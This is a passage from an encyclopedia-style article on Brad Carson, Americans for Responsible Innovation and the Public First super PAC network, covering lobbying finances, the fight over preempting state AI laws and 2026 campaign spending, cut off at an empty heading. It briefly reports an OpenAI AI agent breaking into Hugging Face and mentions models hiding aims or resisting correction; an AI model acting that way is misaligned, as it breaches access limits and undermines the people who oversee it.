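# Brad Carson, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First

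## Carson's path from Congress to AI policy

Brad Carson (born March 11, 1967) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician. He represented eastern Oklahoma in the US House of Representatives, held senior civilian posts in the Army and the Pentagon under President Barack Obama, and later ran the University of Tulsa. He has worked on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024, when he co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for rules on AI. In 2025 he and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First, a network that spends money to help elect candidates who favor such rules.

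Carson has led Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Public First at the same time. ARI's *Team* page still listed him as "Co-Founder & President" on October 9, 2026, well after Public First launched. A *Washington Post* item of July 30, 2026, reproduced on ARI's *In the News* page, reported that several AI policy groups had sent President Donald Trump a letter seeking a government investigation of OpenAI after one of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Carson led the letter as ARI's president, together with Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI.

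ARI and Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the Public First network, are both 501(c)(4)s, named for a paragraph of the US tax code. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as elections are not its main business, and it need not publish the names of its donors. The Public First network also includes three super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. A super PAC must disclose its donors, and it may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. But when a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the nonprofit's name and not the people who financed it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) uses the usual term, "dark money", for groups that spend on elections without disclosing where the money came from. ARI also has its own political committee,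 which reports to the Federal Election Commission as ARI PAC and is not one of Public First's three super PACs.

### Congress, Iraq and the Pentagon

Carson, a citizen of the Cherokee Nation and a former Rhodes Scholar, won Oklahoma's 2nd congressional district in 2000 with 55 percent of the vote. He served from January 2001 to January 2005 and belonged to the Blue Dogs, a caucus of conservative House Democrats. In October 2002 he voted with 80 other House Democrats to authorize the invasion of Iraq, and he won re-election the next month with 74 percent. He gave up the seat in 2004 to run for the Senate and lost to the Republican Tom Coburn, 41 percent to 53.

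That same November, Carson (2004) explained his defeat in *Vote Righteously!*, an essay for *The New Republic*. He described a Sunday morning at a Baptist church in Sallisaw, Oklahoma, where the pastor had invited him to discuss how Jesus would vote. A picture of a fetus some twenty feet high was displayed above the congregation. Carson supported the ban on what its backers called partial-birth abortion but opposed overturning *Roe v. Wade*, and he concluded that no change in his positions would have saved him. He wrote that the culture war was a conflict "about modernity itself," over whether nationality, family and honor still bind people or have become matters of choice. He thought voters who cared more about these things than about health care or the minimum wage had rejected the idea that material concerns are more real than spiritual ones, and he did not consider them deluded. He had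 run seven points ahead of John Kerry, the Democratic presidential nominee, which he noted would have been enough to win in most states.

Carson still believes most of this. In an early 2026 interview for Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, he called the essay "fairly prescient" and said that a Democrat could not win his old district today without something like a ten-year effort to reclaim it. The essay doesn't discuss technology, but its main idea, that people vote on identity and meaning before income, also appears in how he talks about automation. His view of his own party also gives him good reason to look for Republican partners.

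After the Senate race, he ran Cherokee Nation Businesses, the tribe's commercial arm, until December 2008, when he left to deploy to Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer. There he commanded weapons intelligence teams, which worked alongside Army bomb-disposal units and investigated explosive devices and the routes insurgents used to smuggle them. The Army gave him a Bronze Star. From 2010, he taught at the University of Tulsa and directed an energy policy institute.

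Obama then brought him back to Washington as general counsel of the Army, a post he held from 2012 to 2014. He was under secretary of the Army, its second-ranking civilian, from March 2014 to June 2015. In April 2015 he also became acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness, the official in charge of how the Pentagon recruits, pays and promotes people. His main project there was "Force of the Future", a set of reforms to the recruitment, training and management of soldiers and civilian staff. He resigned in April 2016, before the Senate had acted on his nomination to hold the job permanently. He taught at the University of Virginia from 2017 to 2021.

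Carson's Pentagon years shaped his views on AI at least in the area of personnel, where his later advice to the government closely follows what he had tried to do there. He is more guarded about AI's effect on war than many people who work on military AI. According to The Road to Accountable AI's *Brad Carson* (2025), a podcast's summary of an interview with him, he expects AI to shorten the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, without changing the human nature of warfare. He also warned of the American military's habit of looking for technical solutions to human problems. When another host asked how his defense work had formed his view of AI's risks, he gave little detail. In Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, he calls national security one of the great applications of AI and himself "almost uniquely positioned" to advise on it.

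### From Tulsa to ARI

Carson became president of the University of Tulsa on July 1, 2021. During his term the university opened an honors college built around the great books and brought back undergraduate degrees in philosophy, religion and music. He has since defended that choice by citing AI. He told Roll Call that machines will soon take over the work people do for a living, and that the questions left for the next 20 to 50 years will include what a good life is. He admitted the view was "a bit unfashionable".

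Carson was still president of the University of Tulsa when he and Eric Gastfriend, a former chief executive of a digital health startup, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in 2024. *Brad Carson*, an old biography that ARI left on its website, describes him as president of both institutions. His ARI post was apparently unpaid at the time. *Brad Carson to step down as President of University of Tulsa* (Conrad, 2025) quotes him as saying that he had worked on AI policy over the previous year "just as a volunteer".

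On May 6, 2025, Carson announced that he would leave the University of Tulsa on May 31 to lead two AI policy organizations, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its sister nonprofit for research and education, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI) (University of Tulsa, 2025). *University of Tulsa President Brad Carson announces plan to step down* (Johnson, 2025) includes the full text of his letter to the university. In it, Carson called AI the most important issue in the world, predicted that countries would settle the norms for governing it within a few years, and said he wanted to be "involved in this fight". His other reason for leaving was that Tulsa had reached what he called a culminating point, with enrollment up and the finances in order.

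In the letter, his new title was president and chief executive officer of both ARI and CRI. By October 2026, ARI had dropped "chief executive officer" from his listing and listed Gastfriend as co-founder and executive director. The change may mean little, since Carson remained president throughout.

In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, a talk dated May 31, his last day at Tulsa, Carson (2025) went through fourteen questions about AI, including whether it gives anyone a new incentive to build biological weapons, how good Chinese chips are, and what happens to democracy once machines do most of the work. He offered preliminary views on only three. On energy, his old academic subject, he said that American AI data centers might soon need 500 terawatt-hours of electricity, which he compared to the output of 75 more reactors like the one at Three Mile Island. He thought that AI would help military intelligence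 but that rare cases and chaos might keep it out of the most critical parts of combat. He also thought that policymakers had focused too much on generative AI, which produces text and images, and too little on the systems that recommend and predict.

### Present harms and loss of control

People who worry about AI have often split into two camps. One is concerned with existing harms, such as discrimination by algorithms or chatbots that endanger children. The other fears "misaligned" AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, and a loss of control in which people can no longer correct or stop it. Carson argues that the two belong together, for a reason that has more to do with institutions than with machines.

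Carson's argument, as he laid it out for Roll Call, starts with problems people can already see: biased algorithms, dangers to children, "AI psychosis" (delusions that seem to grow out of long conversations with a chatbot), and students who let a language model do their thinking. Each of these weakens people's ability to reason about the future, and with it the health of democracy. A society that later faces misaligned AI will have to respond through its legislatures, courts and schools, which will be harder to use if they have decayed by then.

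Carson is arguing that private harm leads to public decay, not that a chatbot which harms a teenager is technically more likely to escape human control. That link is plausible but open to doubt. He points to social media as a precedent, but he has offered no measure of how much damage AI has done to institutions so far or how much it would take to matter. His argument is also in tension with his own description of members of Congress as overwhelmed by the number of issues before them. A legislator with an hour a week for AI could easily spend all of it on children's safety and none on misalignment.

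Carson told Coruzant Technologies that he wants the companies building the most advanced models to be open about what they are doing and to test the models ahead of time. His examples were testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, coach a child into self-harm, or make a terrorist better at building biological or chemical weapons. One testing regime could then address the concerns of both parents and security officials. All three examples, though, concern what a model will do for or to the person using it. He did not mention testing for loss of control there, which would involve checking for different behavior, such as a model hiding its aims or resisting correction.

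The combination also has political advantages. According to a summary by The Road to Accountable AI, Carson says that the public has disliked AI from the start, unlike electricity or the automobile, and that this has produced rare agreement between skeptics in both parties. When he and Stewart launched Public First, his statement cited "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity", as quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

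Carson does not oppose AI, and calls himself a "super user" of language models for research and writing code. He takes seriously the leading labs' stated ambition to build AI that can do everything a person can. He sees the result as a problem for the whole social contract, raising questions about what it means to be a citizen and what democracy looks like when most people cannot find meaningful work. He thinks the technology will tear the country apart unless its benefits, which he calls AI's "bounty", are broadly shared.

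### What he asks of Congress

Carson thinks the government lacks the people to regulate AI. He told Coruzant Technologies that agencies need more flexible personnel systems and the power to pay higher salaries, because few engineers can do the work and they can make a fortune in industry. In his work with Congress, he puts much of his effort into staff, since members cannot be experts on everything and the aides who advise them tend to know the good and bad uses of AI tools firsthand.

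Carson's fullest statement on what Congress should do is *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (Carson, 2026), which he gave to the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, as ARI's president. The hearing was about Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Carson set out two common criticisms of the law. The first is that Congress never needed to grant such broad immunity, because the courts would have worked out sensible rules case by case. The second is that the law was defensible as written but the courts stretched it, beginning with *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 appeals decision that protected platforms even when they knew about specific harmful content and left it up. Carson did not choose between them, but said that on either account Congress had passed a "meta-law", which settled who would govern a new industry but not how, and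 then found the law almost impossible to revise once the industry had grown powerful.

He concluded that Section 230 should not cover a chatbot's output, because the company that trains and deploys the model plays a large part in creating that output and does not merely host someone else's words. He thought the text of the law already suggested this but urged Congress to make it explicit before a court decided otherwise.

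His other conclusion concerned preemption, the overriding or blocking of state laws by a federal law or order. The states have passed many AI laws while Congress has passed few, so a federal ban on state rules could leave large areas with no rules at all. Carson told the senators that preemption without federal standards would repeat the mistake of 1996: victims would lose their day in court, judges would stop developing rules on liability, and state legislatures could no longer try out their own. If Congress wants to preempt, he argued, it should put a real framework in the empty space, and he gave it three parts to consider:

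- Federal agencies could set liability standards for different categories of risk and revise them as the technology changes.
- Congress could encourage a market in independent audits and safety certification, by favoring certified companies in government purchasing and by giving legal protection to those that submit to outside review.
- AI companies could have to carry liability insurance priced to the capability and risk of their systems, which would compensate victims and make dangerous products more expensive to sell.

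The insurance proposal is hard to apply to the catastrophes Carson also worries about, because insurers price risks from past losses and there are none for a loss of control over AI. The comparison with Section 230 is strongest on inertia, since Congress has had thirty years to rewrite that law. It is weaker where Carson calls the preemption proposals before Congress a form of immunity, because that depends on their wording. A law that blocked only AI-specific statutes, and left ordinary negligence and consumer law alone, would still let an injured person sue.

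In 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI rules, Carson opposed the ban but said in a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation that there was room to debate the preemption of "a targeted set of state AI laws" alongside federal legislation. He has also opposed Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to sue states with certain AI laws or withhold money from them. He is more hopeful about Congress than his account of Section 230 might suggest. He told Roll Call that it "usually does the right thing", and he expects voters' fears about jobs and children to push it into regulating AI.

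## Americans for Responsible Innovation: lobbying and policy work

Carson and Gastfriend founded ARI in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. They launched it publicly in March 2024, so many accounts give 2024 as its founding year. Two of ARI's ten core principles, "building regulatory muscle" and "upskilling government", match Carson's complaint that federal agencies lack the people to regulate AI. Another is to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to oversee it. ARI relies on philanthropic organizations and individual donors, and takes no money from for-profit corporations or entities outside the United States.

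### Which organization lobbies

Press accounts differ on how ARI and its sister nonprofit, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI), divide their work. CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* assigns lobbying, advocacy and political activity to ARI, and issue promotion, research and educational programs to CRI. The split follows tax law. Donors to CRI, a 501(c)(3) charity, can deduct their gifts, and in return the law limits its lobbying and bars it from election campaigns. Donors to ARI, a 501(c)(4), get no deduction.

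ARI's and CRI's tax returns for 2024 are on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofit filings. That year was ARI's first full year and CRI's first year.

| 2024 | ARI | CRI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Spending | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Employees | 8 | None |
| Lobbying | $467,500 to outside firms, plus its own staff's work | None reported |
| Largest program | Advocacy and lobbying, $1,361,479 | Grant to the Aspen Institute, $935,000 |

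The returns confirm that ARI does the lobbying, but they match the official division on research much less closely. ARI spent $542,431 of its own money on policy research and analysis in 2024. CRI, which had no staff, put 98 percent of its first-year spending into educational programs run by the Aspen Institute, a think tank that holds seminars for policymakers. CRI reported that it had reviewed the grant proposal and attended the events it paid for.

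ARI reported that Carson worked ten hours a week as its president in 2024 without pay, which supports his later remark about volunteering. CRI listed another five hours a week, also unpaid. ARI's finances were tighter than its revenue suggests. At the end of the year, $3.1 million of its assets was in restricted pledges that donors had not yet paid, and it had only $30,427 in net assets without donor restrictions.

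### Spending on lobbying

Organizations with their own lobbyists must report their lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 from July through September 2024 and named two staff lobbyists, a former chief of staff to Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and a former White House budget official. The two lobbied both chambers on AI governance in general and on the annual spending bill for the Commerce Department. That bill matters to AI policy because the department enforces export controls on chips and housed the AI Safety Institute, the government's new body for testing advanced models.

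Legis1, a service that tracks Congress, puts ARI's federal lobbying spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026. ARI spent about $2.1 million of that in 2025, which leaves roughly $700,000 for 2024. The quarterly report supports that lower figure, since three quarters at $230,000 come to $690,000.

Some accounts give a figure of about $1.1 million for 2024, which probably counts payments to outside firms twice. Organizations must include what they pay hired lobbyists in their own reports, so ARI's $700,000 should already include the $467,500 it paid such firms that year. Adding the two gives about $1.17 million, close to the higher figure. ARI's tax return lists a still larger sum for "advocacy and lobbying", but that category is broader and includes work to build relationships with officials and their staff.

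By the better estimate, ARI tripled its lobbying between 2024 and 2025. Legis1 lists three outside firms that ARI used earlier: Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid ($600,000), Mindset Advocacy ($240,000) and Navigators Global ($140,000). But ARI's tax return shows that it paid Navigators $240,000 in 2024 alone. The firm may have reported only part of its work as lobbying. In January 2026 ARI hired a fourth firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies, which registered to lobby for it.

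### The fight over the state moratorium

ARI's largest campaign in 2025 was against a moratorium on state AI laws. In May, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the measure to H.R. 1, the tax and spending package that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the package, including the moratorium, on May 22 by a vote of 215 to 214.

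Republicans chose H.R. 1 because it was moving under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, avoiding a filibuster. Every provision in such a bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws does not obviously do that. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million for broadband and AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

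ARI opposed the moratorium in Congress and in public. Legis1 lists H.R. 1 among the bills ARI lobbied on. In early June, while the Senate was considering the package, ARI and other nonprofits launched a petition against the moratorium. ARI also hosted a press conference with state lawmakers, and its campaign drew on a letter to Congress in which 260 state legislators opposed the moratorium. That year, it also set up a website that collected statements against preemption from national figures.

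State legislators were useful allies because Republican senators found it harder to dismiss members of their own party at home, who had written the laws in question, than a Washington nonprofit that wanted more regulation. Their involvement also turned a dispute about AI into one about federalism, on which many conservatives already had firm views.

On June 29, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium, agreed on a shorter version. It would last five years and spare some state laws on children's safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses, a serious concern for Nashville's musicians. Child-safety groups and other opponents objected that the exceptions were too weak, because a state law would lose its protection if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. She then joined Maria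 Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of July 1, with Cruz voting in favor.

Senators disliked preemption less than the lopsided vote suggests. Until Blackburn withdrew from the deal, Republican leaders thought they might have the votes, and after it collapsed, supporters of preemption had little reason to go on record for it. Her change of mind is therefore the most important event to explain, and no public evidence shows that ARI caused it. She said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

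ARI was one of many opponents of the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress against it in May, and 17 Republican governors did so in late June. Unions, parents' groups, musicians and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon also fought it. Many of them had more influence over Republican senators than a two-year-old nonprofit did. ARI can fairly claim to have helped organize the opposition, kept state lawmakers visible, and lobbied on the bill while Congress was considering it. There is no good evidence that the moratorium would have survived without ARI's work.

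#### Preemption after July 2025

Preemption returned within months, when House Republican leaders tried in late 2025 to attach it to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December, which is why Legis1 counts two rejections by Congress that year. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, the order came after Cruz failed to pass a similar measure.

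The order is weaker than the moratorium because a president cannot repeal state laws, which remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants could still discourage states from passing new ones. According to Legis1, 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025.

By June 2026 the debate had moved back to the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were circulating a draft national framework that included preemption. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter urging Congress to oppose the preemption provision. ARI organized the letter with the Alliance for Secure AI, according to a report in *The Hill* listed by ARI.

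This proposal was harder for ARI to fight than the ban proposed in 2025, which had offered states nothing in return. Carson has said that he would discuss limited preemption as part of real federal legislation, and the new draft had a Democratic co-author and at least took the form of such legislation. The argument was therefore partly about how strong the federal rules would have to be before the states gave up some of their own.

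Meanwhile, ARI prepared for states to keep legislating by launching an initiative on September 10, 2026, to promote AI policy in all 50 states. Until then, its work with state lawmakers had largely concerned possible federal preemption. The initiative gives ARI a way to make progress when Congress is stuck, but it also gives ARI more to lose from preemption, since one federal statute could undo the results.

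### Other positions

Much of ARI's work in Congress has been on narrower, bipartisan bills. In 2024 it backed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have permanently established the AI Safety Institute in law, and the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers outside the big companies access to computing power and data. Neither bill is hostile to the industry, and TechNet, a technology trade association, led a coalition in favor of the CREATE AI Act.

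ARI also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, at the request of a person shown in them without consent. Congress passed it in April 2025, and it is the clearest case of a bill on ARI's list becoming law. Cruz was its lead sponsor, so within a few weeks ARI went from supporting one of his bills to fighting his moratorium. As in the moratorium fight, ARI was one of many groups on its side, and the act passed almost unanimously, so it is hard to say that any one group was decisive.

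On national security, ARI favors strict export controls on advanced AI chips. In September 2025 it endorsed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China and certain other countries. An ARI spokesperson said the bill would "take back some control over what technology we're exporting to China." The Senate included the measure in its version of the defense bill, but negotiators left it out of the final text that December.

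ARI's work on jobs has so far focused on measurement. That same September, it organized a letter from 40 economists asking the federal government to collect more data on how AI affects the workforce. It has since supported the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, introduced by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, and a bill from Democrat Mark Warner and Republican Mike Rounds to create an Economy of the Future Commission. These steps are modest compared with Carson's prediction that AI will upend the social contract, but legislators can vote for better statistics without first deciding whether he is right.

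ARI's proposals in 2026 went further toward controlling the most advanced models. In May it proposed requiring AI labs to pass a safety review before winning government contracts. Carson had similarly recommended to the Senate in March that federal purchasing favor certified companies. The government can set conditions on what it buys more easily than it can regulate a whole industry, and large labs want its business. But a lab that does not sell to the government could ignore the review, and so could a foreign developer whose models Americans use.

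The July letter about OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in is the closest ARI has come to campaigning on loss of control. In a *Washington Post* item reproduced by ARI, the signers ask for the support of independent auditors and point to "the broader vulnerabilities" that the incident revealed. They wanted outsiders, rather than the company, to establish what had happened. ARI released its own AI governance framework on August 10.

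ARI has also taken up data centers, which many voters encounter as a local dispute over land and electricity. The issue gives ARI another way to reach people who have no opinion on misaligned AI. In a national poll that Morning Consult conducted for ARI in July 2026, 71 percent of more than 2,200 registered voters favored stricter rules or limits on building data centers. Because ARI is an advocacy group, the exact figure should be treated with some caution.

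### ARI PAC

ARI also gives money to politicians through ARI PAC, which is separate from the Public First network and has Gastfriend as its treasurer. As a conventional PAC, it can contribute directly to candidates but may accept no more than $5,000 a year from each donor.

Some records for the 2024 election cycle describe an ARI committee as a hybrid PAC, which has a conventional account for candidates and a second account for unlimited independent spending. It appears to be the same committee that was active in 2026. ProPublica's *Americans For Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (Ari Pac)* shows one registration, on December 11, 2024, under the same full name and treasurer. It shows no financial reports for the 2024 cycle, which is unsurprising because the committee registered five weeks after the election.

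Gastfriend reported in ARI PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) that the committee had raised $162,500 in contributions between January 1 and June 3, all from individuals, and had given $107,000 to candidates and other political committees. It had $73,596 left. The committee reported no independent expenditures, so it was operating as a conventional PAC, whatever its registration allowed.

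In the last three weeks of that period, ARI PAC made twelve contributions totaling $20,000, mostly of $1,000 each, to politicians in both parties. The Republicans included Senators Pete Ricketts and Jon Husted and Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China. The Democrats included Representatives Pat Ryan and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, the committee where the moratorium began. Sums this small can help ARI's lobbyists get into fundraisers and stay on good terms with members who handle AI bills, but they will not decide an election.

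Four people each gave $5,000 to ARI PAC in those three weeks. One worked on the technical staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. That gift was a personal contribution, so it does not break ARI's rule against corporate money. Another donor worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. One of the other two had exceeded the annual limit, and the committee was arranging a refund.

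## Public First: spending on the 2026 elections

Carson and Stewart announced Public First in late 2025 in response to Leading the Future, a super PAC network that had launched that August. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future wants a single federal law on AI to replace state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its backers believe regulation protects the largest companies and helps China.

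Leading the Future copied the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a model in which an industry builds a large fund, punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules, and supports its friends in both parties. Much of the effect comes from deterrence, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose after millions of dollars in attack ads may decide not to sponsor an AI bill.

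Public First's founders meant it to weaken that threat by giving such legislators a well-funded defender. They set out to raise $50 million and to back candidates of both parties who favored AI safeguards and export controls on advanced chips. In February 2026 they planned to support 30 to 50 candidates in state and federal races. One of the group's early ads praised Tennessee senator Marsha Blackburn's work on children's safety online. Her change of mind had defeated the moratorium on state AI laws.

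### From donor to advertisement

Most of the money enters the network through Public First Action, the nonprofit, which can spend it on lobbying or issue ads, or give it to a super PAC. Citation Needed's *Public First* identifies Carson as the leader of Jobs and Democracy PAC, which works in Democratic races, and Stewart as the leader of Defending Our Values PAC, which works in Republican ones. Each super PAC hires a media firm to buy advertising and reports the purchase to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

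Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 10, lists $212,520 for television and $209,269 for digital advertising in support of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate. The committee bought both through Bryson Gillette, a firm with an address in Santa Barbara, California. The money can be publicly traced only as far as Public First Action, the committee's largest donor.

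Public First PAC, the third super PAC, has raised most of its money from named individuals, including several Anthropic employees who gave between $250,000 and $1 million each in June. It has passed about $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC and $300,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, and has bought no election ads of its own.

The receipts in the table come from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC data. The transfers come from the filings, as reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026). The figures for Republican races come from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*.

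| Super PAC | Raised by September 30, 2026 | Received from Public First Action | Direct election spending by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $20.74 million | $15.4 million | $18.49 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | $8.41 million | $7.9 million | $7.88 million |
| Public First PAC | $4.91 million | $1 million | None |

The three super PACs raised about $29.7 million by the end of September, excluding transfers between the committees. The first column adds up to more because it counts those transfers twice.

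Leading the Future has a similar structure, with Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. It gave each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). But Leading the Future is itself a super PAC, so it has to name its donors.

### How much Public First raised and spent

Public First Action had raised nearly $50 million by February 2026 and had more than $50 million by April. That month Leading the Future and its affiliates put their total at more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). On June 30 Public First announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organizers attributed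 the surge to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favored regulation. Anthropic gave a further $20 million in July, which probably took the total past $100 million.

Those totals come from the group's own announcements. By the end of September, Public First Action had given the super PACs about $24.3 million, less than a third of what it had announced by June. Anthropic had barred the use of its gifts for elections, so a large part of the fund could not be spent on campaign ads.

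In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. That is nearly twice what Defending Our Values PAC spent directly on Republican races. The project fits Carson's view that his side needs Republican partners, and this kind of project can continue after an election.

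Transformer counted $26.4 million in direct election spending by the network through early December. Sledge's October analysis put primary spending at about $23.3 million, and the network spent roughly $1.1 million more on the general election, for a total of about $24.5 million. Nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from the Bores race, where Transformer counted $15.03 million and Sledge counted $13.16 million.

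The lower figure is more likely to be correct. Citation Needed also lists $13.2 million for Bores. Adding Leading the Future's $8.2 million gives $21.4 million, which nearly matches Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks in that race. The tracker uses both the notices that committees file within a day or two of an ad purchase and their later periodic reports, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so it may have counted some purchases twice. The committees' full post-election reports, due on December 3, could show which figure is correct.

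### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties, which brought it closer to a similar law in California. Leading the Future supported the final version but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

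In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic primary in effect decides the winner. If he lost, legislators elsewhere would have reason to hesitate before writing AI laws. Public First existed to protect candidates like him, so it could hardly stay out of the race.

Leading the Future spent more at first. By June 4, according to Transformer, Think Big had spent $4.17 million opposing Bores, while Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.01 million supporting him. Two other super PACs, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent about $2.5 million more supporting him. AI company employees also gave directly to his campaign, including $186,000 from Anthropic's staff and $57,500 from OpenAI's, even though OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the attacks.

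Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $3.9 million by its June 10 filing. Based on the lower estimate of its final total, it spent more than $9 million in the last two weeks of the race. The money from Public First PAC's named donors arrived in the same period, including a $2 million transfer on June 12. In total, Public First spent about 60 percent more to support Bores than Leading the Future spent to oppose him.

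The ads contained little detail about AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him. In one of them, a robotic voice claimed to be an AI super PAC, paid for by Trump's biggest donors and built to destroy Bores.

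Leading the Future also attacked Bores over his former employer, the data company Palantir, and its contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Winsome Marketing, a marketing blog, pointed out that one of Palantir's co-founders supported Leading the Future. Public First replied that "right-wing billionaires" were trying to buy the seat. Both networks had evidently concluded that Manhattan Democrats would respond more to Trump and immigration than to rules on reporting AI incidents.

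Bores, whom Leading the Future had singled out, lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Bores finished second, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act without drawing the attacks that Bores did, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Hashim and Irwin reported that Lasher has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

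It is hard to know what effect the money had. Before the vote, Fortune wrote that the attacks seemed to be helping Bores, because they let him run as the man the AI industry feared. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI." But he lost, even though Public First had put more than half of its direct election spending behind him. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a strict AI bill might notice his loss as much as the support he received.

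### Democrats and Republicans

Public First's spending looks heavily Democratic overall but heavily Republican if Bores is excluded. The first two rows below use the candidate figures in Sledge's analysis of the primaries. They count money spent opposing one Republican in a Republican primary as Republican-side spending, because it was meant to help another Republican.

| Spending | Democratic side | Republican side | Democratic share |
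|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries | $15.95 million | $7.36 million | 68% |
| Primaries without Bores | $2.79 million | $7.36 million | 28% |
| Primaries and general election without Bores, plus gifts for Scott Wiener | $6.95 million | $7.88 million | 47% |

The last row includes $3.5 million for Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's AI law and ran for Nancy Pelosi's old House seat in San Francisco. That is about three times the $1.1 million usually reported as the network's entire general-election spending. The figures differ because Public First gave money to another super PAC that supported Wiener, including $3 million in October, according to Hashim and Irwin. The FEC counts an ad as direct spending by the committee that buys it, so these gifts do not appear in the totals for Public First's own super PACs.

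Apart from its spending on Bores, the network divided its money fairly evenly between the parties, roughly as Carson and Stewart had promised. The Republicans it spent the most to support were Carlos De La Cruz in Texas ($1.49 million) and Representative Celeste Maloy in Utah ($999,000). In Florida's 25th district, Defending Our Values PAC spent $857,000 for Scott Singer and $740,000 against a Republican rival, Daniel Franzese.

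The network fell well short of its plan to support 30 to 50 candidates, at least in federal races. Its own super PACs spent money to help 13 candidates, or 14 counting Wiener. State races and the nonprofit's issue ads would add to that number.

Koltai, who examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat, found that both AI networks paid for ads that seemed to support or criticize Trump depending on the voters they wanted to reach. In Texas, Public First's super PACs ran such ads for De La Cruz and for the Democrat Colin Allred, and neither ad mentioned AI. These ads may be an effective way to win, but they make it harder for Public First to argue that voters chose these candidates for their positions on AI.

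#### The dispute over Valerie Foushee

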